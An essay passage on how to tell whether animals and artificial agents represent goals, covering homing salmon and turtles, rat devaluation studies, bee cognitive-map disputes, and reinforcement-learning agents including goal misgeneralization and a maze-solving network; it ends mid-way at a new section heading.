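Putman, Lohmann and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for Geomagnetic Imprinting as a Homing Mechanism in Pacific Salmon*, used 56 years of fisheries records for sockeye salmon from the Fraser River in Canada. These fish usually spend two years at sea, and must go round Vancouver Island by a northern or a southern passage to get home. The share that took the northern passage varied from 2 to 85 per cent. If the fish were looking for the magnetic field they had met at the river mouth two years earlier, more of them should have used the passage whose field was more similar to it.

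Fewer fish took the northern passage when the magnetic intensity there differed more from the earlier intensity at the river mouth (a correlation of −0.58), and more took it when the intensity at the southern passage differed more (0.64). More fish also took the northern passage when the water was warmer (0.69), perhaps because warmer water kept them further north at sea. Magnetic intensity and temperature together accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the route. Putman and colleagues attributed 16 per cent to intensity alone, 22 per cent to temperature alone, and the other 28 per cent to the two in combination.

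The 16 per cent is the best evidence for magnetic imprinting, and it is fairly modest. There were also exceptions. In 2008 the field at the northern passage was closer to the earlier field at the river mouth than in any other year, but only 10 per cent of the fish used that passage. Putman and colleagues attribute this to the cold water that year, which would have left more fish in the south. More generally, the field drifted gradually while a growing share of the fish used the northern passage, so anything else that changed steadily over the same decades might also correlate with the route.

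A study of turtle nests on the east coast of Florida compared different places and years, so it does not depend on a single trend. If turtles look for the magnetic inclination they learned as hatchlings, nests should become denser where lines of equal inclination have moved closer together along the coast, and sparser where the lines have moved apart. Over 19 years, nest density rose by an average of 35 per cent where the lines converged and fell by 6 per cent where they diverged. Turtles that nest on beaches with similar magnetic fields also tend to be genetically similar, even if the beaches are far apart, as we would expect if turtles sometimes mistook one beach for another with a similar field.

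Experiments with magnets have given mixed results. Green turtles with magnets on their heads were worse at getting back to their nesting island from about 100 kilometres away. However, Benhamou, Sudre and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Geomagnetic Cues in Green Turtle Open Sea Navigation*, point out that after nesting, such turtles can migrate more than 2,000 kilometres no differently from turtles without magnets. This shows that no one cue guides the whole journey, but not that turtles never use a magnetic signature, since an animal that has already chosen its course may be able to keep to it by the sun or stars.

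### Whether the destination is learned or inherited

The Florida nests do not show that turtles learn their destination, because turtles that had inherited a preferred magnetic inclination would also nest closer together when the lines converged. Lohmann and Lohmann think learning is more likely, partly because an inherited value would become less accurate with each generation as Earth's magnetic field drifted.

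More direct evidence comes from young salmon and turtles that people raised or released in new areas. Many of them later returned to the new area to breed instead of going where their parents had come from. This makes an inherited destination unlikely, but the animals might have learned the new place's smell rather than its magnetic field. Turtles nest several times in their lives, so they could also learn a beach's signature on their first visit as adults if they got there by following experienced turtles. There is no evidence so far that they follow other turtles this way.

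Such transplants could separate what a turtle learns about its home from what it inherits for the journey out. State of the World's Sea Turtles' *The Mystery of Getting Where They Need to Go* warns that if hatchlings inherit their responses to ocean fields, moving them to a population with a very different route would fail. A transplanted hatchling might learn its new home but never return, because its inherited responses took it the wrong way on the journey out.

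### Learning where the food is

Turtles can learn a magnetic signature. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Dancing turtles unlock scientific discovery* (2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Kayla Goforth and colleagues, which used the behaviour captive loggerheads show when they expect food. They lift their heads out of the water, open their mouths, flap their flippers and sometimes spin round, which the researchers call dancing.

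Lim and colleagues give details for 16 of the young turtles in that study. For two months, the turtles experienced two magnetic fields on alternate days, one from near Virginia and one from near Newfoundland. Half were fed only in the Virginia field and half only in the Newfoundland field, so a general preference for one field could not explain the results. The researchers then tested each turtle without food for 20 minutes in each field. In the 15 turtles that Lim and colleagues reanalysed, dancing was significantly more common in the field where they had been fed.

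IFLScience's *Watch Turtles Boogie When Magnetic Fields Say Food Is Near* reports that the turtles could still tell the fields apart four months after training ended, and that one group later learned another pair. Mackiewicz and colleagues repeated the basic result with 16 other turtles and a pair of fields from near Haiti and the Turks and Caicos Islands.

These experiments show that a turtle can remember what the field was like where it got food, but not that it can use the memory to get there, because the turtles were tested in a bucket and couldn't travel. The field might simply have become a trigger for dancing. The green turtles that swam north or south in the other experiment were steering, but nobody had controlled what they learned or when.

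### A goal that experience sets once

These animals only partly fit either side of Price's contrast. Each keeps the same goal for life, its birthplace, as a fixed-goal system would. But its early experience sets that goal, so two animals near each other at sea may be heading for different places.

Suppose two turtles meet on the coast where the inclination is 57 degrees. One hatched at 56 degrees and swims south, while the other hatched at 58 degrees and swims north. We can ask why the first turtle went south *rather than* north, the kind of question Price's view seemed to require. The answer comes from something that happened to each turtle and left a trace in it, whereas for a bee that could go to only one patch, the answer could come only from evolution.

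Price could agree that there is a trace but deny that it represents a goal. The trace might be purely descriptive, recording what the magnetic field is like at home, while the swimming has the constant function of getting the turtle there. This is a good reply, but it would apply equally to the bee dance if every flight is for nectar. Price needs a reason to treat the location as part of the goal for the bee but only as information for the turtle.

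Adult turtles raise a further problem, because they travel between feeding grounds and nesting areas throughout their lives, and females typically nest every two to four years. A turtle may have one mechanism that compares the present field with whichever remembered signature matters on that trip. If so, its navigation system has varying goals, and by Price's own test the birthplace would count as one of the goals it represents. If turtles instead use a separate mechanism to return to their nesting beach, that mechanism has a fixed goal. Nobody knows which is true. Turtles may also update what they know about the beach each time they nest, in which case even the separate mechanism's goal would not be strictly fixed. Salmon that spawn once and die are closer to what Price had in mind.

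It is also unclear whether the goal is the place or its magnetic signature. Kemp's ridley turtles nest mainly on a 30-kilometre stretch of beach in Mexico. According to one model, a turtle that returned after ten years to the magnetic inclination it had learned would arrive about 23 kilometres from where it hatched. The turtle has missed its goal if the remembered value stands for the birthplace, but has reached it if the value stands only for an inclination. As with the plankton that follow a lamp, it is best to state both what the behaviour follows and what it normally achieves.

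### Changing the signature and following the animal

The most informative experiment would change the magnetic signature that young animals learn and see where they go as adults. Salmon are the more practical choice, since loggerheads in some areas need about 30 years to mature. Researchers could keep young salmon in tanks at a river mouth during the period when they probably imprint, with half in the local magnetic field and half in a field that matches a place 200 kilometres up the coast. They could then release all the fish together and record where each one first reached the coast on its return.

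| Where the fish from the altered field arrive | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| About 200 kilometres up the coast, by different routes | One learned signature sets the destination, as Ward's test requires. A chain of cues from the journey out would not lead there. |
| The same place as the other fish | The destination is inherited, or the fish learned it from other cues, or the altered field came at the wrong age. |
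| No particular place | The treatment disrupted navigation. This is no evidence of a stored destination. |

A third group, exposed to the magnetic field of a place only 100 kilometres away, would show whether a smaller change in the magnetic signature produced a smaller change in destination. The researchers would have to record where the fish went before they came close enough to smell their real river, because the smell might draw them back to it.

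Even after a clear result, Price could still call the signature a record of where home is. A quicker experiment with young loggerheads could help. Researchers could train turtles to expect food in the magnetic field of one place, as Goforth and colleagues did, then tether them in a pool and expose them to fields from north and south of that place. If the turtles swam towards it in both cases, the researchers could train them on a second place and test them again. A turtle that changed direction to match the new place would have a varying goal, and it would be pursuing that goal with the same magnetic sense that probably helps it find its nesting beach.

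## Testing animals by changing the goal

Training a turtle to expect food in a second place would change where its goal is. Psychologists more often change whether an animal still wants the reward it has been working for. Their standard method, outcome devaluation, removes the reward's value without changing the apparatus.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive. The rat may eat its fill of them just before the test, or it may eat some and then get an injection that makes it ill.
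3. The rat returns to the lever, but pressing no longer delivers anything. The experimenter compares its presses with those of rats that still like the pellets.

If presses still produced pellets in the last step, the rat could learn during that step that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without pellets, it can rely only on its memory.

A rat might also press less because illness had made it dislike the whole cage. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes two experiments that controlled for this. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another food whatever they did. The experimenters then used illness to give some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. All the rats had been ill, but those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others. They must have kept some record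 of which food they had earned by pressing.

The psychologists Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla later compared two actions in the same rat. They taught rats one action for pellets and another for sugar solution, then made one of these rewards unattractive. The rats did less of the action that had earned that reward. General sickness or a dislike of the cage would have reduced both actions.

### Learning that the food is no longer worth having

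Carruthers says in *On being Simple Minded* that a rat that has been ill after eating a food will stop working for it only if it has encountered the food again since. Similarly, hungry rats work no harder for a food than nearly full ones do, unless they have eaten that food when hungry. Dickinson explains this by proposing that rats have basic drives and separate represented goals, such as eating a certain food, and that experience has to connect the two.

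This makes a negative result hard to interpret. Thirst affects how hard rats work for sugar solution only if they have already tried the solution when thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe an experimenter who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting them to work harder for the solution. If nothing changes, the experimenter may conclude that the rats aren't acting on any desire, when they may never have tried the solution when thirsty.

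### When rats keep pressing

Some rats keep pressing a lever for food they would no longer eat. In 1982, Adams reported that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 rewards in training, but not if they had earned 500. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit. The usual explanation is that the sight of the lever now triggers the press without involving any record of the food.

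Dickinson suggested in 1985 that a habit forms when the animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it does and how much it gets, so the amount of practice may not be what matters. Suppose that, on average, every tenth press brings a pellet. A rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute then goes from 2 pellets a minute to 4. Suppose instead that a pellet becomes available about every 30 seconds and the next press delivers it. The same increase in pressing then raises the rat's intake only from about 1.90 to 1.95 pellets a minute. Rats on the second kind of schedule tend to be less sensitive to devaluation.

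Later experiments also count against a simple rule about practice. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), 13 rats worked in short trials that each began when a lever slid into the cage. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but quickly lost that sensitivity with further training. By contrast, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) reports that after at least 100 sessions, 44 rats still pressed less for alcohol if they had just drunk some. Some of these rats became less sensitive over time, while others became more sensitive.

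Habits have been even harder to produce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. Two of these were attempts to repeat the only published study that had found such an effect.

The conditions of training may matter more. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson taught three- and four-year-olds to perform two actions, each of which played a different cartoon clip, then showed them one clip until they were bored with it. Children who had been free to choose between the actions in training preferred the action that played the other clip. Children who had practised each action just as often, but with only one available at a time, still performed both equally. So a child or a rat that fails the test after one kind of training might have passed it after another.

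### Two criteria for acting on a goal

Okasha describes two criteria that Dickinson proposed for calling an action goal-directed in the narrow sense that excludes habits. Under the goal criterion, the action must be sensitive to whether the animal currently wants its outcome, which devaluation tests. Under the causal criterion, the action must also be sensitive to whether it causes that outcome.

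Experimenters can test the causal criterion by giving the reward for free. If a pellet is as likely to arrive when a rat does nothing as when it presses, pressing is pointless, even though pellets still often follow it. Rats then press less. When Colwill and Rescorla gave away one of two rewards, rats cut back on the action that earned it and kept up the other. But if a signal accompanies each free reward, both rats and people keep acting as though their actions were causing rewards.

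The two criteria are easy to confuse. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes devaluation as a way to test whether an animal's goal can combine with new knowledge, and gives the example of moving the water in a maze. But moving the water does not change how much a thirsty rat wants it. If the rat stops going to the old place, it shows that it knows where the water is, whereas a rat that stops working for food that made it ill shows that its wants have changed.

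A stricter test of the causal criterion cancels the reward whenever the animal performs the action. In one experiment, a pigeon learned that a small light predicted food and pecked at the light. The experimenter then withheld the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, so the food returned, and the pigeon began to peck again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

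The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this situation might reasonably go on believing that its action works, because it still gets food some of the time. They had in mind chicks that kept running towards a food bowl that moved away as they approached. The chicks still got food on about 30 per cent of trials. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this account doesn't fit the pigeon's cycle, because the pigeon started pecking again after *not* pecking had brought it food. This seems right, since the pigeon apparently pecked because the light had come to signal food, regardless of what pecking did. An observer who saw only a chick running after its bowl would have had good reason to call its behaviour goal-directed in the broad sense, since the chick would adjust its course as the bowl moved.

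### What devaluation can miss

Devaluation detects a goal that can stop guiding behaviour. It therefore suits a varying-goal system such as a rat, which eats many foods and has to learn which are worth the effort. A fixed-goal navigator might not need to be able to abandon its goal. If going home has always been the best way for a salmon to breed, natural selection is unlikely to have favoured salmon that give up after a bad experience.

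Suppose a warehouse permanently closes its loading bay, but nobody updates the delivery robot that stores the bay's location. The robot keeps driving there, going round any obstacles. It fails the devaluation test, but on Ward's test it represents its goal, because an engineer could still send it elsewhere by changing the stored location. Similarly, a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes may still try three shops to find a packet. Failing the devaluation test shows only that the goal has persisted after losing its value.

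Passing the test does not establish everything Ward requires either. A rat that stops pressing has some record of the food, but the record may affect only that one action. Experimenters could test this better by teaching the rat to get the same food by pressing a lever and by pulling a chain, then devaluing the food and seeing whether both actions declined. Better still, they could jam the lever while the rat wanted the food and see whether the rat went straight to the chain.

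Testing a homing animal in this way would be difficult, because nobody knows how to make a birthplace worthless to a turtle. If experimenters could do this, they would learn something from a turtle that went elsewhere, but very little from one that swam home as usual.

### Whether acting on a goal requires a grasp of causes

Carruthers accepts that rats meet both criteria, but denies that an animal has to meet the causal one to have beliefs and desires. A bird that flies back to a store of seeds needs to know where the seeds are, but it does not have to think that flying in a certain direction will cause it to arrive. Similarly, someone who wants a beer and remembers that there is one in the fridge often just starts walking to the kitchen, without thinking that walking there will cause them to arrive.

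Okasha agrees that the criterion is too strict. An animal may need causal knowledge to reason that if it did one thing it would get another, but acting on a belief and a desire can be simpler than that. He would instead call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits that this is vaguer. It also depends on how good people are at thinking of simpler explanations. For example, *Portia*'s detours looked planned until someone tested how the spiders respond to horizontal lines.

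Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell whether a bee's "cognitive map" stands for anything to the bee, unless the map can produce behaviour that makes sense given its content. It isn't enough that the bee usually does something useful, because evolution can make behaviour useful in normal conditions without any reasoning by the animal. Researchers therefore have to test the animal in conditions its ancestors didn't meet.

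They are right that unusual conditions are needed, but the altered relationship can be spatial as well as causal. For example, an experimenter can carry a bee in a dark box to a place it was not expecting. The bee's old course is now wrong, and what it does next may show what it knows about where things are.

### Carrying a bee to a new starting point

Suppose a bee has learned to fly from its hive to a feeder 300 metres to the east. An experimenter catches it as it sets out and releases it 400 metres north of the hive. What the bee does next depends on what it has stored.

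| What the bee uses | Its flight from the release point | Where this takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Its old course to the feeder | 300 m east | 400 m north of the feeder |
| A vector home that it associates with nearby landmarks | 400 m south | The hive |
| That vector plus the one from the hive to the feeder | 500 m on a bearing of about 143° | The feeder |
| A map | 500 m on a bearing of about 143° | The feeder |

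The last two rows are the same, so even a perfect shortcut does not prove that the bee has a map. The bee could also head for a landmark it knows from its usual route, which would look like a shortcut from some release points.

In 1986 the biologist James Gould reported that bees released in this way flew directly to their feeder if there was a prominent landmark nearby. Without one, they flew off on their old compass course. Others could not reproduce his results directly. The biologist Fred Dyer tried a similar experiment with one release site at the bottom of a quarry, where the bees couldn't see the landmarks on their usual route. Bees caught on their way to another feeder and released in the quarry flew off on their old course. Bees caught on their way to the quarry and released on higher ground headed for the quarry. A map should have worked from both places, but a remembered view would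 work only from the higher ground.

### The dispute over cognitive maps

Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*, finds that the two sides largely agree about what an insect would need in order to have a cognitive map. Supporters believe that insects combine what they have learned into a single layout that they use to decide where to go. Opponents believe that the information stays in separate processes for separate tasks, and that the brain weighs and combines only their outputs. The leading figures, Randolf Menzel and Rüdiger Wehner, trained in the same place with the same mentor. In 1990 they wrote together that neither ants nor bees have a cognitive map, but Menzel later changed his mind about bees.

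Some of Menzel's evidence comes from bees that had never foraged more than a few metres from their hive. When he and his colleagues released them at random points much further away, the bees returned quickly. According to Carruthers, the researchers allowed that the bees might have either built a map on their first flights around the hive or learned a separate vector home for each of several landmarks.

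In 2014, Menzel and other colleagues tried to rule out the separate vectors. A bee that follows a stored vector by the sun has to know the time of day, because the sun moves by 15 degrees an hour on average. The researchers anaesthetised bees long enough to make their internal clocks run late, then released them away from the hive. If a bee's clock is three hours slow, it should misjudge direction by about 45 degrees, and a 400-metre flight home should end some 300 metres from the hive. The bees first set off in the wrong direction, but once they had discovered the mistake, they flew home as accurately and as fast as bees with normal clocks.

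This is good evidence that the bees were not relying on the sun for the last part of the journey, but weaker evidence that they had a map. A group of critics including the biologist Thomas Collett replied that the bees could have compared the skyline with views they remembered from near the hive, which would not require a clock. Bees and ants do use remembered views to find their way home, so the dispute is about how far from home those views can guide them.

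Wehner's side can cite the desert ants that searched for a second feeder after finding the first one empty. The ants needed a shortcut of about 4.1 metres that they had never walked. Two stored vectors and a running total were enough to calculate it.

An earlier experiment by Wehner and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a map. They used barriers to make Australian desert ants go out by one route and return by another. When they moved homebound ants onto the outward route, the ants behaved as if they were lost, although they used that route on every trip. An animal with a single map of the area ought to know where it is on a familiar path, whichever way it is going. However, the result may not apply to bees, which see the landscape from above.

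### Why a map would matter

An insect that stores only vectors can head for a place only if it has already visited that place or followed a dance for it. With a map, it could also head for a place it had only seen. Suppose a bee on one of its first flights passes a pond but doesn't stop, and weeks later the colony needs water. If the pond is on the bee's map, the bee can work out a course to it from the hive or from any feeder.

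A bee with a map would also need a directive state, separate from its information about the landscape, to pick a destination. In the models that Wehner favours, the two are much harder to separate, because a memory of a feeder may include both its location and a tendency to go there when hungry. Dhein criticises the philosopher Michael Rescorla for overlooking this. Rescorla argued against Millikan that science has found a clean division between information and motivation in bees, but he relied mainly on research by scientists who think bees have maps.

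### Carruthers's case for simple minds

Carruthers argues that bees have beliefs and desires whether or not they have maps. He sets fairly demanding conditions. Beliefs and desires must be distinct states with parts, and the parts must affect how the states work together to produce behaviour.

He doesn't think flexibility is enough to show that an animal represents a goal. An Australian digger wasp builds a tower over her burrow, three times as long as her body, and adds a bell on top to keep out a parasitic wasp. If an experimenter buries the tower while she is building it, she keeps building until it is high enough. If the experimenter buries it after she has started the bell, she doesn't notice, and the bell ends up half on the ground, where it is useless. Each stage is flexible, but she seems to have no idea what the whole structure is for.

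Carruthers thinks bees do better because they can use the same information for different ends. Suppose a bee knows of nectar 200 metres north of the hive. If it is at the hive and wants nectar, it flies 200 metres north, and if it is at the nectar and wants to go home, it flies the same distance south. He describes these as two small inferences from the same belief but different desires.

The flight home is the weaker example. A bee that adds up its outward journey can return by reducing the total to zero, without using any belief about where the nectar is. A better example would be a bee that used its knowledge of the nectar's location to reach a third place.

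Carruthers considers whether bees might instead have a separate system for each task. They would need at least five, including one for returning to the hive and one for following a dance, and each would have to repeat the same calculations of distance and direction. He calls this "wildly implausible". But separate systems for choosing a destination could share a single steering circuit, as in the simulated insect that finds both its nest and its feeder. Sharing the circuit would avoid the repeated calculations without requiring a general store of beliefs.

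He also points out that bees weigh different kinds of information. They are less likely to dance for weak nectar, for a distant source, or when a storm is coming. So the value of the food and the distance to it affect a single decision, but a fairly simple mechanism could produce this. It could subtract an amount for distance from the richness of the nectar and start a dance if the result was high enough.

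His most striking evidence is an experiment by Gould on a lake. One group of bees learned to visit weak sugar solution on a boat in the middle, and another visited a feeder on the shore at the same distance from the hive. When Gould made both solutions much stronger, both groups danced, but no recruits flew out to the boat. As he moved the boat towards the far shore, more of them came. Bees seemed to check each dance against a map and reject some of them. But in 2008 Wray and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that bees did not reject dances for the middle of a lake. Until someone explains the difference, Gould's result is weak evidence that bees check dances against a map.

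Gareth Evans's work also raises a philosophical worry. A thinker who can think that nectar is north of the hive, and that pollen is north of the hive, should be able to think that nectar is north of pollen. If a bee can't, perhaps its states don't have parts. Carruthers replies that bees may have no use for such thoughts, just as people could work out that mountains are harder to eat than rocks but don't bother to.

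That reply works if bees have maps, because they could then use the relation between the nectar and the pollen. If they have only vectors to and from the hive, Carruthers has to say that they can't make the inference, which is not much like a person never having thought about eating mountains. The ants that went from one feeder to the other give him some support, because they used a relation between two places whose positions they had learned only relative to the nest. But subtraction explains how they did it, and it is debatable whether an animal that can subtract two vectors has a thought about either place.

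On the present evidence, bees have changeable goals that are partly separate from their information. For example, hunger can determine whether a displaced bee flies towards its feeder or its hive. It is less clear that they have beliefs with parts. To investigate further, researchers could train bees to visit two feeders with different scents, then put them off one scent in the laboratory and release them at a third place. A bee that flew straight to the other feeder would have used what it knew about places to serve a want that had just changed. If it flew to the feeder whose scent it now disliked, it might be acting out of habit, or it might not have learned to associate the scent with the place.

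## Judging artificial agents with fixed goals and with goals given by instruction

Researchers can study an artificial agent in ways they cannot study a bee. They know what they rewarded during its training, they can record and alter any part of its network, and they can run identical copies of it through thousands of tests. But they still have to decide which of the things they find should count as its goal.

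Some artificial agents learn to do one thing, such as collecting a coin in a video game, and resemble an animal that always returns to its birthplace. Others get a new task each time, as bees do when they follow a new dance. The most familiar agents of this second kind are language models that act on written instructions.

### Goals that come from a history of reward

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether an artificial system has goals depends on how it learned. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies the correct answer each time. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by guessing, receiving the right label and adjusting its connections. Its guesses had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a numerical reward, and its actions affect what it encounters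 next, so it may have to do something unrewarding now to reach a reward later.

A method called Q-learning shows how a system can learn this. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate according to the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

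Suppose a robot has to open a door, which gives no reward, and then pick up a parcel, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the trip. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and it corrects half of each error. On the first trip, the error for opening the door is 0 and the error for picking up the parcel is 10, so the parcel estimate rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for opening the door is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The robot comes to favour opening the door because it can then pick up the parcel.

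According to Butlin, a system has goals if it learned to choose its outputs by a process that is sensitive to their consequences and promotes reward over a whole series of actions. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, but it has no goal.

Whether a system has goals in Butlin's sense is a different question from whether it represents them. One kind of reinforcement learning averages the total reward that has followed each action and stores nothing about where the action leads. Butlin says that a system trained this way has goals. But a robot that works out a route from a programmer's map and destination, without having learned anything, doesn't have goals in his sense. That robot could easily pass Ward's test, because its stored destination can produce many different routes.

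Suppose one network learns to deliver parcels by reinforcement learning, and a second learns to imitate it by supervised learning and ends up with the same connections. Butlin holds that only the first has goals, because the second's training was not sensitive to the consequences of its actions. But both would respond identically to a closed aisle, or to the same change made inside them by an engineer, so Ward's test has to treat them alike. Learning history may explain why the first network has a standard of success, but it can't show what either network contains.

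Butlin also denied that language models have goals if they have learned only to predict the next word of existing texts, because their predictions do not affect the words that follow in training. Many models have since had further training. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) mentions reinforcement learning that taught language models mathematical reasoning. A model that learns from rewards for a whole chain of steps would seem to meet Butlin's condition.

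### Skilled agents that miss the coin

An agent's history of reward can be consistent with more than one goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin earned a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they usually ignored the coin and went to the end.

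The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. In training, the coin, the right-hand end and the wall beside the coin were always together. Further tests suggested that the agents were moving right rather than heading for the wall.

An agent can reach the end of the level without any state that stands for it. It could tend to move right wherever it is, and jump or wait when something is in the way. The experiment is good evidence of what the agents' behaviour was directed at, but it isn't good evidence that they represented it.

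In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were more keys than chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. They had learned to pursue a means to the reward even when it was no longer useful.

Varied training can prevent some of these errors. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

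Researchers also need a baseline, because an agent will sometimes run into a coin by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected 59.13 per cent of the coins after they had moved, while a comparison agent collected 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. Another training method produced an agent that turned back for the coin.

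Sometimes there is no obvious fact about which goal a reward was for. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The object it had been rewarded for reaching was both yellow and a line, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the trainers wanted it to find lines.

### Moving the target inside a maze-solving network

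One of these agents had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put the cheese elsewhere and found that the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Using three measures of distance, they could predict its choice correctly in 82.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes. Always guessing the cheese would have been right in 71.4 per cent. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it.

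The researchers then looked inside the network at a stage about halfway through its processing, where it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In eleven of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To see whether these eleven channels affected the agent's choices, the researchers replaced the values in them with values from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the point where the two routes divided changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

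The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. They scored each attempt by the typical probability of the moves on the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

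This resembles resetting a fly's goal with a laser, but the researchers could try every square of the maze instead of two directions. The edited value leads to whatever moves the maze requires, and moving it changes where the agent tends to go. The network therefore does fairly well on Ward's test.

But the channels may only record where the cheese is. If so, editing them would be like showing the agent cheese that isn't there, and would not change its tendency to approach cheese. Price could accept all the results and say that the record is purely descriptive. A better test would be to leave this record alone and change something else in the network so that the agent went to the corner instead of to the cheese.

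Mini and colleagues did not identify a comparable set of channels for the corner. There may not be one, because a general tendency to move up and to the right, built into the network's connections, would often take the agent there. The network may therefore have a state for the cheese, whose position varies, and none for the corner, which never moves. That would fit Price's contrast between fixed and varying goals quite well, but the researchers would have to search for a corner signal to find out.

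### When many goals require a model of the world

An agent that receives different goals may need to know more about its surroundings than one that always does the same thing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world can serve as its own model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem, with four main conditions, that counts against Brooks's claim for one class of agents.

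- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads to a given state never changes.
- The agent can observe the whole state of the environment, has at least two possible actions, and does not choose between them at random.
- It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences.
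- For every goal with up to n subgoals, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often.

If n is greater than 1, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

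Suppose that P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with up to 11 subgoals, the estimate will be within about 0.19 of the true value. If it can handle goals with up to 101, the estimate will be within about 0.06.

In the proof, we offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a gate opens on 80 per cent of pushes. We ask the agent either to make its first move left and then have the gate open on at most 70 of its next 100 pushes, or to make its first move right and have it open on more than 70. A good agent goes right, because it is much more likely to achieve that goal. If we replace 70 with 90, it goes left. By trying other numbers, we find that it switches at about 80, and from this we can estimate how often the gate opens.

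Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's last condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. The researchers also proved that an agent that optimises only the immediate results of its next action need not contain a model of its environment.

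The theorem also does not apply to an agent with one fixed goal, because the method requires observing what the agent does when it has different goals. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the CoinRun agent contains a model of its game, or that a salmon contains a model of the sea.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything, provided that δ is less than one half. It also shows that goals offering a choice between only two sequences are enough, at least for agents that don't choose at random. Cifuentes points out the odd consequence that an agent's choices can reveal how the states are connected even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals concern the real states and not their appearance. After its first move,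 the agent can succeed by moving at random, without ever detecting that it has succeeded. The result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking a long time.

### Why a model is not a goal

The theorem proved by Richens and colleagues shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. They stress that it does not show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. An enormous table listing a good move for every combination of goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, and we would not need to suppose that it planned anything.

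The theorem also takes the goal as given. To recover the model, an investigator has to know which goal the agent has on each trial, and the proof doesn't cover how the agent encodes that goal. In the terms used for animals, a world model is a descriptive state. An accurate map of a warehouse is useful for reaching any shelf, so it can't by itself determine which shelf a robot goes to.

The phrase "world model" adds to the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for models that predict the results of actions, programs that generate video, and learned simulators, among other things. Some of these do not choose actions.

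Amir and colleagues object to sharply separating an agent's description of the world from its goals. They suggest that an agent's goals determine which differences between situations it represents. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all the routes there as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. If they are right, we could learn something about an agent's goals from how it classifies situations.

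But the classification would not be enough to identify the goal, because a person who wanted to avoid the café would divide the routes in the same way as one who wanted to visit it. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a preference among kinds of experience, so an investigator still has to find out which group of routes the agent prefers.

### A language model in a grid world

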